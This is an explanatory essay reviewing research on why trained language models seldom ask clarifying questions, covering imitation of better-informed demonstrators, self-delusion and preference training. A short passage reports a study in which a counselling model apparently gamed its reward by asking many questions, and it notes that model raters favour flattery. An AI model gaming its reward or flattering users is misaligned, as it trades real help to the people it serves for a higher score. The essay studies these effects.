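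Su and Healey also extended the training conversations with turns written by GPT-4o, and varied how many of the added turns had the assistant ask for clarification. This made little difference. The result fits the arithmetic above, since the original conversations already showed when to ask, but for the same reason the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the overall rate of questions. The test turns also came from the same benchmark as the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to ask in a context its examples cover, but not whether it would also ask in a different context, such as about a colleague's Thursday.

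### Why the examples may leave out the relevant cases

Developers can only teach the pattern if their data contain incomplete requests, with questions in reply. There are several reasons why they may not.

One reason questions are rare is that people who write examples tend to write complete requests. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) recommends training on specific instructions paired with answers that follow them, which is sensible if the aim is to make a model follow instructions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats each demonstrated reply as "a golden answer" in its mathematical account of SFT. A writer who needs such an answer has good reason to put everything it depends on into the request. If the writer does leave out a detail, that detail may not exist. An invented manager has no real colleague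 called Ana, for example, so no one can say whether Ana is free on Thursday, and the easiest way to finish the example is to write a plan without asking.

The format of training examples can also discourage questions. If an example has one request and one reply, a question takes up the only reply, so the user never gets a plan. To show why the question was worth asking, the example needs at least two more turns, one for the user's answer and one for the plan based on it. Shaikh and colleagues (2024) observe that the datasets and methods for fine-tuning language models assume a single step of interaction.

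Many demonstrators are themselves models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT stage of the open model Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Su and Cardie found that GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 almost never asked for clarification when told to answer. If an older model also guesses instead of asking when it writes training examples, a newer model that imitates them will learn to guess.

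Records of people talking to each other have a different problem. Su and Healey note that leaving things out makes communication efficient, especially between people who share a perspective. A manager's deputy who sits next to Ana already knows about her Thursday and has no reason to ask. People who don't share that background may still guess and correct any mistake later, particularly when a mistake would do little harm.

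### People who build first and ask later

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) shows what guessing looks like in human data. It examines 100 conversations in which two people, an architect and a builder, built structures out of coloured blocks in a world like that of the video game Minecraft. Only the architect could see the target structure, and only the builder could place blocks.

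Madge and colleagues studied 40 places where experts had marked a word such as "that" or "this" as possibly referring to more than one thing. They found only one that was even loosely related to the subject of a later clarifying question. Much of the ambiguity was harmless. For example, when an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" covers.

Some guesses led to extra work. One architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder built without asking what this meant and later had to revise extensively. Builders often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?", which invites a correction. This works well with blocks because they are easy to remove, but it would work less well with a plan that colleagues had already started to follow.

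But the builders did ask about missing facts. When an architect wanted two more blocks without giving their colour, the builder asked "what color blocks?", and another builder asked how a pair of blocks "should be oriented". There were 182 clarifying questions, and 77% of the conversations had at least one. A model trained to imitate the builders would therefore learn to act on ambiguous words and to ask for missing details of the task. The manager needs the second habit, which appears in these data because the builder lacked information that the architect had, and the architect was there to answer.

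Madge and colleagues also gave language models the conversations up to the relevant points. At the 16 places where an ambiguous word referred to something in the block world, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question 5 times and the human builders never did. The model's prompt required it to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, so this difference is not evidence that the model had a stronger habit of asking. The study also does not measure whether the model's questions would have saved any work.

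### Fine-tuning on UltraChat

The block-building conversations suggest what a model could learn from human examples. In their 2024 study, Shaikh and colleagues tested how SFT on a dataset that developers have used to train assistants changes a model. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, for three passes through a filtered version of UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations, and saved ten versions at even intervals. Each version then took the supporter's part in the emotional support conversations, as GPT-3.5 had.

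A search of the assistant's side of UltraChat conversations found a question of any kind in only 11.8% of the samples. The share with a clarifying question must be smaller, since the search also picked up offers of help and rhetorical questions. The share of individual replies with a question is probably also below 11.8%, because one question anywhere in a conversation was enough to count. The frequency argument depends on whether information was missing when the assistant asked, which the search did not check.

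Shaikh and colleagues found no correlation between the number of training steps on UltraChat and the model's agreement with the human supporters on when to ask. This was true for both follow-up questions and questions about meaning, and agreement stayed below a kappa of 0.3 throughout training.

This is what one would expect if a model can learn little from UltraChat about when a supporter should ask, but the test could have missed an effect. With only ten versions of the model, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation could also be weak if the model changed early in training and then stayed the same.

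The fine-tuned model still asked questions. Follow-up questions made up 20.0% of its messages, below the rate for the human supporters but well above the rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Questions about meaning made up only 0.5%, compared with 3.1% for the humans. A follow-up in every fifth message is a lot for a model whose training conversations mostly had no assistant questions. But the model had instructions to act as a supporter and was continuing conversations in which a human supporter had already asked questions, so it could imitate those. An assistant responding to the manager's first message has no earlier questions to imitate.

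### What the model does in a case it never saw

The case against the frequency argument is that models don't treat every context separately. Suppose the training data contain 940 complete requests, all answered directly, and no incomplete ones. A model that answers every request and a model that asks whenever something important is missing fit these data equally well, so what a model does with an incomplete request depends on how it generalises.

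The model might generalise from other questions. If the data show an assistant asking for travel dates before booking a hotel, the model could learn to ask for any fact that a plan depends on. It might also draw on pretraining text, which includes many descriptions of careful secretaries, consultants and project managers who check that colleagues are available before they hand out work. If SFT teaches the model to act as a careful helper, it could start asking about availability even if no SFT example shows it.

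But the model could just as well generalise from the 940 direct answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* describes instruction tuning as conditioning a model more strongly to complete any question with an answer. On that account, SFT teaches the model to respond to every request with an answer, even when the request is incomplete.

Assistants can learn to ask clarifying questions instead of answering directly. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' agency, 12 older models scored below 10% for asking clarifying questions. Four models that were new at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. It is unclear from the scores whether the improvement came from better examples, later stages of training or broader generalisation.

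One older model in that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 67%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the query, even a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. This may partly explain why it asked so rarely in Su and Cardie's test, where the prompt included an instruction to answer. A model that had learned to ask whenever it lacked an important fact should not stop because the user wants a shorter reply. Other models were not as sensitive, so this weakness looks specific to one model.

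Comparing a model before and after tuning can show what the tuning changes. Jung and colleagues made this comparison for three model families in their study of replies to Reddit posts. In two of them, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-3-30B, the base models, which had only been pretrained, produced more requests for both information and confirmation than the tuned versions. In the third, Llama-4-Maverick, the tuned version produced more.

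These results show that tuning does not always suppress questions. They also show that a model can write questions before seeing any examples of an assistant's replies, so this ability does not depend on SFT. But only OLMo-2 had a separate version from after SFT. The tuned versions of Qwen and Llama had also been through later training, so their results can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training or RL.

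Jung and colleagues' counting method complicates the comparison between base and tuned models. When a reply contained several questions, they counted each as a fraction of one. A reply whose only question asked for information would therefore count as one request for information, while a reply that asked the same thing and added a rhetorical question would count as half. The tuned Qwen model did produce more rhetorical questions than its base version, so part of its apparent decline in requests for information may come from the counting. This explanation is less likely for OLMo-2, whose tuned versions produced no more rhetorical questions and fewer suggestions, offers and requests.

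A base model may also produce questions for reasons that have little to do with missing information. Given a Reddit post, it may continue with a question because Reddit users often reply with one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* adds that a base model may respond to a question with more questions because its training text contains lists of them. If a base model followed the manager's request with "Who is free on Thursday? Who is on leave? What is the budget?", it might only be continuing a list, and could write a fourth question instead of waiting for her to answer the first.

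## Why demonstrators who already know the answer teach guessing

If a model asks too little because its examples contain few questions, collecting more examples won't help when the demonstrators had information the model doesn't have. They never needed to ask about Ana, so their replies contain no questions about Ana, whether there are a thousand replies or a million.

### Copying managers who have seen Ana's diary

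Suppose the examples come from managers who could see Ana's diary while they divided up the work. They chose plan A when she was free and plan B when she was not, so their plans were worth 8.8 on average. The developer kept each request and the plan that followed, but not the diary. In the data, identical requests are followed by plan A 70% of the time and plan B 30% of the time, and nothing in the text explains the difference.

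The best-fitting model reproduces the frequencies in these data. It picks plan A with probability 0.7 whether or not Ana is free, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Ana on Thursday | Plan the model picks | Probability | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | A | 0.49 | 10 |
| Free | B | 0.21 | 6 |
| Away | A | 0.21 | 0 |
| Away | B | 0.09 | 6 |

The model averages 6.7, which is 2.1 less than the managers achieved and less than the 7 it would get by always choosing plan A. It uses plan B as often as the managers did, but on random days instead of the days when Ana was away.

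More data of the same kind only brings the model closer to picking plan A 70% of the time. After 1,000 examples it might pick plan A 68% or 72% of the time, and after a million it would be very near 70%. A larger model would do no better, because the missing fact is not in the text. The training loss cannot fall below 0.61, which is the entropy of the managers' choices given the request alone. If the model could also see the diary, the loss would fall to zero.

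An assistant that always gives the more common kind of reply would choose plan A every time and get 7, but plan A isn't always the better bet. It is better only when Ana is free more than 60% of the time, while the managers choose it more often than plan B whenever she is free more than 50% of the time. If Ana were free 55% of the time, this assistant would still always choose plan A and get 5.5, when plan B would have given 6.

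Neither version asks about Ana, even though asking would be worth 8.3 after subtracting the manager's effort. The managers' examples contain no such question, so the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between a teacher's behaviour and the best copy of it the "imitation gap". They prove the general form of the 70/30 result. If o is what the student can observe and s is the full situation, then

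student's choice probabilities given o = average of the teacher's choice probabilities over all situations s that look like o

Their example is a game with several doors. One door has a reward of 1 behind it, but it opens only with a fixed code that the player must discover by trial and error. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each round, has a reward of 2, and each of the rest has a penalty of 2. The teacher knows where the 2 is and always goes straight there. A student that copies the teacher opens an unlocked door at random, and with four doors it loses two-thirds of a point per round on average. It never tries the locked door, although a player who knew the code would earn 1 every time.

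Like the question about Ana, the locked door is a dependable option that a well-informed teacher doesn't need. When Weihs and colleagues trained players on this game, pure imitation scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and combining it with imitation in standard ways scored −0.17, because a player that has learned to open unlocked doors must unlearn the habit and then find the code by chance. This obstacle should be smaller for a language model, which can already write a question and is far more likely to try one than a player is to guess a long code.

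In a second experiment, students had to find a goal on a grid while seeing only a few squares around them, and their teachers could see equally far or farther. Students learned to search almost as well as possible when the teacher's view matched their own, but did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther. The widest differences in view did not always produce the worst students.

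Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, adds a second predictor, trained to reproduce the teacher's action from what the student can see. The student learns mainly by imitation where this predictor succeeds and mainly from reward where it fails. ADVISOR scored 1 on the door game. For the manager's request, the student would copy the demonstrators' layout and tone, which don't depend on the diary, and learn from reward whether to choose plan A, plan B or a question. The tests mostly involved navigation, and Weihs and colleagues say the method still needs testing on natural language.

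### Mistaking its own plan for evidence

Copying the managers can also distort what the model predicts after it has chosen a plan. In the managers' data, plan A is perfect evidence that Ana is free:

P(free | plan A) = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 1

This is correct when a manager who has seen the diary wrote the plan, but wrong when the model picked the plan without seeing the diary, because the model's pick is not evidence that Ana is free on Thursday. The probability that she is free is still 0.7. But a model that has written "Ana takes Thursday" and continues as the managers would have continued will write as though she is certainly free. It might book her for a client call that afternoon, and it has no reason to ask whether she is free because it already treats that as certain.

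*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly predicts a prize whenever it observes the expert opening a box. When the model has to choose, it cannot see where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it then applies what it learned from the expert, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, though the probability is one half.

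Ortega and colleagues call this "self-delusion". It comes from conditioning on an action when the situation calls for an intervention. Conditioning means updating on the action as a clue to whatever led someone to take it, which is appropriate when the expert acts. An intervention sets the action independently of the hidden fact, so the action is no clue to that fact. In the notation of causal inference,

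P(free | do(plan A)) = P(free) = 0.7

The term for how likely a manager was to choose plan A drops out, leaving the original probability. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects," so the model should still update on what happens next, such as a reply from Ana.

The mistake can also make a model keep a bad plan after a correction. Suppose the managers sometimes misread the diary, choosing plan A 95% of the time when Ana is free and 5% of the time when she is away. The model has written plan A, and the user replies that she thinks Ana is away. She is answering from memory and is right nine times in ten. The chance that Ana is free is now 0.21, so the model should switch to plan B. If it also counts its own plan as evidence that Ana is free, it calculates that chance as 0.83 and keeps plan A.

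Ortega and colleagues simulated this effect with five slot-machine arms, the best of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who knew which arm was best and chose it 60% of the time. The model did not know which arm was best. In three runs of 20 rounds, it conditioned on its own past choices and settled on the wrong arm in two of them, once playing the same bad arm in 19 of the 20 rounds. In another three runs of the same length, it treated its choices as interventions, tried more arms early on, and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run.

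Three runs are only an illustration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ran the same kind of game 100 times per setting, for 2,000 rounds each, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In some settings, a learner that conditioned on its own past choices picked an arm at random and kept playing it, so it was right only one time in five. Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching" and note that engineers have seen it in self-driving systems that repeat their last steering or braking action. In other settings, the learner did as well as the expert, and a slight change in how reliable the expert or the feedback was could determine which outcome occurred.

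Chat formats mark which turns the assistant wrote, but this doesn't solve the problem, because in supervised fine-tuning the demonstrators wrote those turns. If they had seen the diary, the model learns to treat the assistant marker as a sign that the author knew about Ana's Thursday. That is no longer true when the model writes the turn itself.

### Ortega and colleagues' remedy

Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching" to prevent self-delusion. The model first predicts what the expert will do. It then picks its own action, which is added to the history, and the expert reveals what they would have done in its place. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Since the actions in the history are now the model's own, they carry no information about the hidden fact, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence of it.

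This requires an expert available during training, so it does not work with a fixed set of recorded conversations. If the model picks plan A where the recorded manager picked plan B, the record does not show how that conversation would have continued. Another conversation that starts with plan A is no substitute, because it probably comes from a week when Ana was free. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence.

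*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a more optimistic view of combining the two kinds of training. It argues that a model can learn the structure of a task from a large set of recordings, and that a little online fine-tuning can then remove the delusion.

Even with an expert present, counterfactual teaching would not make the model ask about Ana. It corrects what the model concludes from its plan, but the first choice is still drawn from the managers' 70/30 mix and worth 6.7. This matters little in the slot-machine game, where a wrong arm uses up one round and gives some information, but the manager has only one Thursday, so the model can't try again.

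### When imitation can still work

Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can eventually match a better-informed expert if the history at some point reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. Training must also cover the situations the learner's own actions lead to, either by asking the expert what to do there or by comparing the learner's behaviour with the expert's.

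The last condition was tested on a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner could sense only whether it was running too fast or too slow. A learner trained only on recordings did much worse when it could also see its last five steps, even though those steps contained information about the target. A learner that the expert corrected during training showed no such sharp decline.

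A draft plan may meet these conditions. The manager reads it and says that Ana is away, and the assistant switches to plan B. But the guarantee is about average performance over a very long interaction, where a bad first plan barely affects the average. It does not cover a plan that the assistant has already sent to the whole team. An expert who never asks also can't show the learner how to find out sooner that Ana is away, only how to respond once it knows.

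*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for deciding whether imitation can succeed when the expert and the learner observe different things. In one example, the expert is a driver who hears car horns, while the learner has only images. Such an algorithm needs a diagram of what causes what, and nobody has one that covers everything a manager might leave unsaid.

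For language models, the argument about guessing fails when the context contains the missing fact. If each training example includes Ana's diary, the model can learn to check it and get the full 8.8 without asking anyone. Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion is negligible when the model's observations reveal enough about the hidden fact. But the assistant must also have the diary when people use it, because it can't learn from those examples what to do without one.

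The argument also fails when the demonstrators lacked the fact and asked for it. A model that copies managers who wrote to Ana before planning will ask too, and its plans are worth 8.3 after the deduction for asking. The Minecraft builders who asked about block colours were demonstrators of this kind.

Mixing the two kinds of demonstrator can make a model worse, even when the added examples are better. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples from managers who asked, and adds 1,000 from managers who had the diary. The new plans are worth more, 8.8 against 8.3. But nothing in the model's input shows which kind of manager to imitate, so it asks half the time and guesses the other half, and its average falls from 8.3 to 7.5.

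Even when the data contains questions, a model may be unable to use the answers. In TEACh, a collection of human dialogues about household tasks, one person steers a robot through a simulated house and can question a second person who knows what needs doing. In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) looked at tasks in which the robot had to fetch something from a closed container, which they took as a sign that the person steering would have needed to ask where it was. These made up 23% and 25% of the tasks in two test sets. None of the three models they tested completed any of these tasks by using the answer, and the few successes came from finding another copy of the object.

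Min and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid imitation learning for such tasks, and their evidence on copied errors supports this. People put an object down and immediately picked it up again in about 28% of the test demonstrations. The model that imitated individual actions did the same in 45% to 47% of its attempts, sometimes ten or more times in a row. But the two models that planned at a higher level also ignored the answers, so imitation cannot fully explain the problem. All three models were specialised systems built by 2022, and none had to write its own questions.

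### Teachers who have seen the solution

Recent experiments with language models show a similar effect in mathematics, where the privileged information is a worked solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems with and without seeing the solution. On 100 fairly hard problems, seeing the solution raised the model's score from 0.30 to 0.98 and reduced its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from about 183 per response to 9.

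They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own responses. Training on responses written without the solution lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, only from 54.8 to 51.0. Training on responses written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2. Every response in both sets was correct, just as every plan from the managers with the diary was right for the day.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the model no longer expressing uncertainty. It copied a confident style that made sense only with the solution at hand. However, the responses written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so this comparison doesn't show whether the damage came from leaving out the doubt or the working. The experiment also doesn't involve asking anyone for information. The model could have worked out the solution from the problem, but it couldn't work out Ana's Thursday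 from the manager's request.

A privileged teacher does not always do harm. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) had a student model attempt mathematics problems, then trained it to match a teacher's word-by-word predictions for those attempts. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, and in some versions it could see the answer or a solution. Qwen3-1.7B improved by 1.8 percentage points when the teacher saw nothing extra, by 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem, and by 3.1 when it saw a polished solution. Most of the 3.1-point gain therefore did not come from the privileged information.

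The kind of attempt the students made mattered more. When they wrote long chains of reasoning during training instead of short direct answers, the same teachers made them worse than before training. Kim and colleagues also found large drops in performance when a teacher with the full solution scored a student's own attempts. Training on the student's own behaviour, which Swamy and colleagues' theory recommends, therefore does not always protect against the harm from a teacher who already knows the answer.

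### A student that may ask

In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) keep the privileged teacher but let the student find out what the teacher knows. In the ADAPT test, an assistant prepares breakfast in a text-based simulated home. There are eight tasks, such as making toast and coffee, and 16 simulated users with about 14 preferences each, five or six of which usually matter for a given task. For example, one user wants non-dairy milk, and another wants the cereal in the bowl before the milk. The assistant can't see these preferences, but it can ask about them, and a language model answers as the user.

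The training method, Reflection-DPO, first has the student attempt a task. At each step, a teacher also chooses an action. Both are the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, but only the teacher has the user's preferences. If their actions differ, the method shows the student both and prompts it for a question that would have helped it predict the teacher's choice. For example, if the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the student might ask about toppings.

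The student tends to produce a question even when nothing is missing, so the method tests each one:

usefulness = P(teacher's action | history and question) − P(teacher's action | history)

Both probabilities come from the student. If the teacher's action was more likely than the student's own choice, the method uses the teacher's action as the preferred example. Otherwise it uses the question, provided its usefulness exceeds a threshold. If the question doesn't meet the threshold, the method falls back on the teacher's action, or discards the step if the student gives that action too low a probability. DPO then trains the student to prefer the chosen example to its original choice. About 37% of the training data were questions.

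In Ana's case, suppose the student picks plan A and the teacher, who has seen the diary, picks plan B. The student gave plan B a probability of only 0.3, so a question about Thursday could help a lot, and training would favour the question over plan A. If the student picks plan B and the teacher picks plan A, training would favour plan A over plan B, because the student already considered plan A more likely. These two comparisons rank the question first, plan A second and plan B third, which is the right order when plan A has a probability of 0.7.

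The usefulness formula differs from the value of a question in two ways. It ignores the stakes, so a question about a garnish can count as much as one about an allergy. It also, as Patel and colleagues write it, adds the question to the history but not the user's answer, so a question that merely mentions almonds might pass because it makes adding almonds more likely.

The table shows the results for users whom the model had not met in training.

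| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, never allowed to ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained on the teacher's actions without questions | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Trained with questions, using SFT instead of DPO | 34.9% | 2.9 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Untrained, made to ask before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, who knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

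The assistant trained only on the teacher's actions did worse than one that could never ask. The difference is in the same direction as in Ana's case, where copying the informed managers gives 6.7 and choosing plan A gives 7. But the drop is too large for averaging alone to explain convincingly. This version also trained on teacher actions that the full method would have discarded as too improbable, and the score counts every preference as violated when the assistant fails to finish that part of the breakfast.

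SFT on the same chosen examples barely improved on the untrained model, although more than a third of the data were questions. Patel and colleagues blame overfitting, since the dataset had only about 5,000 examples. Reflection-DPO's advantage therefore depends on the training method as well as the questions in the data.

Reflection-DPO's additional questions were worth asking only if answering them took the user little time or effort. The trained model asked 7.2 more questions per task than the untrained one and satisfied 8.6 percentage points more of the preferences, or about 1.2 points per question. Asking before every action added another 12.9 questions, which gained only about 0.6 points each, partly because many were about things the assistant could have checked, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Patel and colleagues did not penalize questions during training, and they acknowledge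 that their model asks more than it needs to. In Ana's case, the same procedure could favour a question even when she is 98% likely to be free, because the teacher would still occasionally choose plan B.

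## How ratings of single replies discourage questions

In preference training, which usually follows supervised fine-tuning, raters compare two candidates for the assistant's next message. If one is a plan and the other is a clarifying question, the raters can judge the complete plan, but they never see what the user's answer to the question would have led to.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that assistants so often pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it because they are trained on ratings of single replies. Their experiments don't test this directly.

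### Rating plan A against a question

Suppose a developer asks many managers, each with a colleague like Ana, to choose between plan A and the question "Is Ana free on Thursday?" For 70% of them, Ana is free and plan A would work, so they choose it. The other 30% know that plan A would fail, so they choose the question. Plan A wins 70% of the comparisons.

This example favors the clarifying question, because these managers know about their own Thursdays. Hired raters judging an invented request have no real Ana to plan around, so they can't tell that Plan A fails, and it would probably win more than 70% of their comparisons.

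A model that imitated these choices would still ask 30% of the time, but preference training has a different effect. DPO compares the model's current probabilities, P, with those it had before this stage, P₀. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log (P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log (P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)) ] )

where σ converts any number into a probability, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the σ term for plan A equals 0.7, the share of raters who chose it. To get there, the odds of plan A against the question must grow by a factor of (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 4,800. A model that started out asking half the time would end up asking about once in 4,800 requests. Real training may stop well short of this, but the pressure is towards turning a 70% majority into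 near-certainty.

### Showing raters the rest of the conversation

Now suppose the managers answer the question and see the plan that follows. Managers whose Ana is free get plan A, and those whose Ana is away get plan B. Asking the question gives every manager a suitable plan, while giving them all plan A without asking suits only 70%.

A simple vote could still go against the question. The 70% of managers whose Ana is free get plan A either way, so they would rather have had it at once than spend a little effort answering. Only the other 30% gain from the question, which gives the same split as before. The question does better if the developer counts how much each manager gains or loses, which gives an average of 8.3 with the question and 7 without it, or counts the share of managers who end up with a suitable plan.

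### Preference training on UltraFeedback

In their 2024 study, Shaikh and colleagues tested how preference training affects the questions a model asks. They started with the version of their UltraChat-trained Mistral 7B that agreed best with the human supporters. They trained it with DPO for three passes through UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection of rated replies, and again saved and tested ten versions.

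Agreement with the humans on when to ask fell as training went on. The correlation between training steps and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for questions about meaning. The study also counted acknowledgements such as "I see", for which the correlation was −0.89. All three correlations are statistically significant, because the threshold for ten versions is a magnitude of 0.63.

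A correlation measures how steadily agreement fell, but not how far. When Shaikh and colleagues compared the SFT and DPO models directly, kappa fell from 0.18 to 0.15 for follow-ups and from 0.12 to 0.10 for questions about meaning, and the margins of error are much wider than these drops. Some decline was also likely because they started from the best of ten versions, whose score was probably partly luck, although luck would explain an early drop better than a steady decline.

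Follow-ups fell from 20.0% of the model's messages to 16.0%, while questions about meaning rose from 0.47% to 0.93%. That rise probably amounts to about four more messages, so it is weak evidence of any change. Still, the model had not stopped asking what people meant, so that cannot explain why the timing of its questions got worse.

Shaikh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. After DPO, the models' rate of questions and acknowledgements fell by 12.1% on average, and their agreement with the human supporters fell by 42.5%. After reinforcement learning against a model of the raters' judgements, they fell by 7.0% and 39.0%.

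To look for a cause, the researchers searched UltraFeedback for replies that contained a question. They found one in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. If only one of two replies contained a question, that reply therefore won at most about 43% of the time. (The study also gives 18.4% as the figure for the dataset as a whole, so one of the two may be mislabelled.)

The search counted every kind of question, including offers of further help, and didn't control for the quality of the rest of the reply. If weaker models write worse answers and also tend to end with "Would you like to know more?", their questions will turn up in rejected replies even if raters don't mind questions.

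### Newer evidence about raters

The models and data in that study date from 2023 or earlier. Preference training has not stopped all later models from asking clarifying questions. The newer models that often asked them in HumanAgencyBench had presumably been through some form of preference training.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained a small network to find recurring differences between the paired replies in seven preference datasets, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each one changed a reply's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of human comparisons, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised the win rate by 7 percentage points. This difference was present in 24% of the comparisons. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of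 answering directly lowered the win rate by 14 points.

A difference of 7 points means direct advice wins about 53.5% of the time, a much weaker preference than 70/30. But with β at 0.1, the DPO formula would still multiply the odds of direct advice by about 4. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these data may learn to avoid all uncertainty.

These estimates are correlations, so raters may have been reacting to something else that tends to accompany direct advice. Preferences also often conflicted between datasets. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies, liked an informal tone that raters in another dataset strongly disliked. The preference against questions among HH-RLHF raters may therefore not hold in the data developers use now.

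Many developers also replace human raters with models, which can add biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of four reward models (models trained to predict raters' judgements) and several general language models. The general language models favoured flattering replies about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A similar test could show whether current reward models mark down a question about Ana more than a manager would.

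Raters who see a single reply don't always prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question. *CLAIM* compared a system trained to clarify with other models. GPT-5, three experts and a group of general users each judged the replies in pairs, seeing only the user's query and the two replies. The trained system won more often than it lost against most of the other models. However, the queries came from benchmarks built to test clarification, where a question is often the right reply.

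Ratings can also push a model to ask too many questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties during training as the model finds ways to earn reward without improving. In its clinical counselling experiment, the method added a penalty for asking two or more distinct questions in one reply, which suggests that the original reward had encouraged them. A counsellor's questions can look attentive in a single message, but the rater has to guess what happens next.

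### Double-turn preferences

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to rate a question by the answers it leads to. They call these ratings double-turn preferences because the assistant takes two turns before the rater judges the question.

They used factual queries with one or more accepted answers, and created a simulated user for each answer. The model writes six candidate questions for each query. A user simulator, which knows the answer its user wants, replies to each question, and another model then gives that user a final answer. The score for a question is

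score = users who get the answer they wanted / all users

A direct answer is scored in the same way, except that every user gets the same answer. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages questions that help nobody. DPO then trains the model on the resulting preferences.

For the manager's request, there would be one user for whom Ana is free and one for whom she is away. Plan A would score 0.5 and the question would score 1, so training would favour the question. But each answer is represented by only one user, however common the answer is. If Ana were free 98% of the time, the scores would be the same, although the question would then not be worth the manager's effort.

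Penalising questions can cause the opposite problem. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), an interactive benchmark for ambiguous requests, penalises questions that resolve nothing, but only lightly at first, because it would otherwise favour models that make assumptions. It divides the penalty by a constant of about 2 to 3 for each preference the user has not yet revealed. If the constant is 2, a useless question receives an eighth of the full penalty when three preferences are unknown, and half when one is unknown.

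Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on queries from AmbigQA and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. The models first learned to ask clarifying questions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on questions that GPT-4 had written. The test used 1,960 AmbigQA queries, and GPT-4 played the users. The table shows F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how well the models' answers matched the ones the users wanted.

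| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly, SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO on double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

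The study's headline gain of about 5% is the difference between the two kinds of DPO for models that always ask. That difference ranged from 4.4 to 5.6 points. The single-reply ratings came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. Starling only ranked questions against other questions, so the result shows that it was worse at picking useful questions, not that it rates direct answers higher than questions.

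The simulated users may also have made questions look more useful than they were. Asking with double-turn training raised Llama 2's score over answering directly by 11.4 points on ambiguous queries and by 12.9 on unambiguous ones, which should not need a question. Gemma's gains were 11.8 and 14.6. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. Another possible reason is that the simulator knew the answer and could hint at it, since the researchers filtered out only replies that contained the answer itself. A real user who wants to know who played Annie can't give such hints. A manager who knows about Ana's Thursday can give the missing fact, so this problem would matter less for her request.

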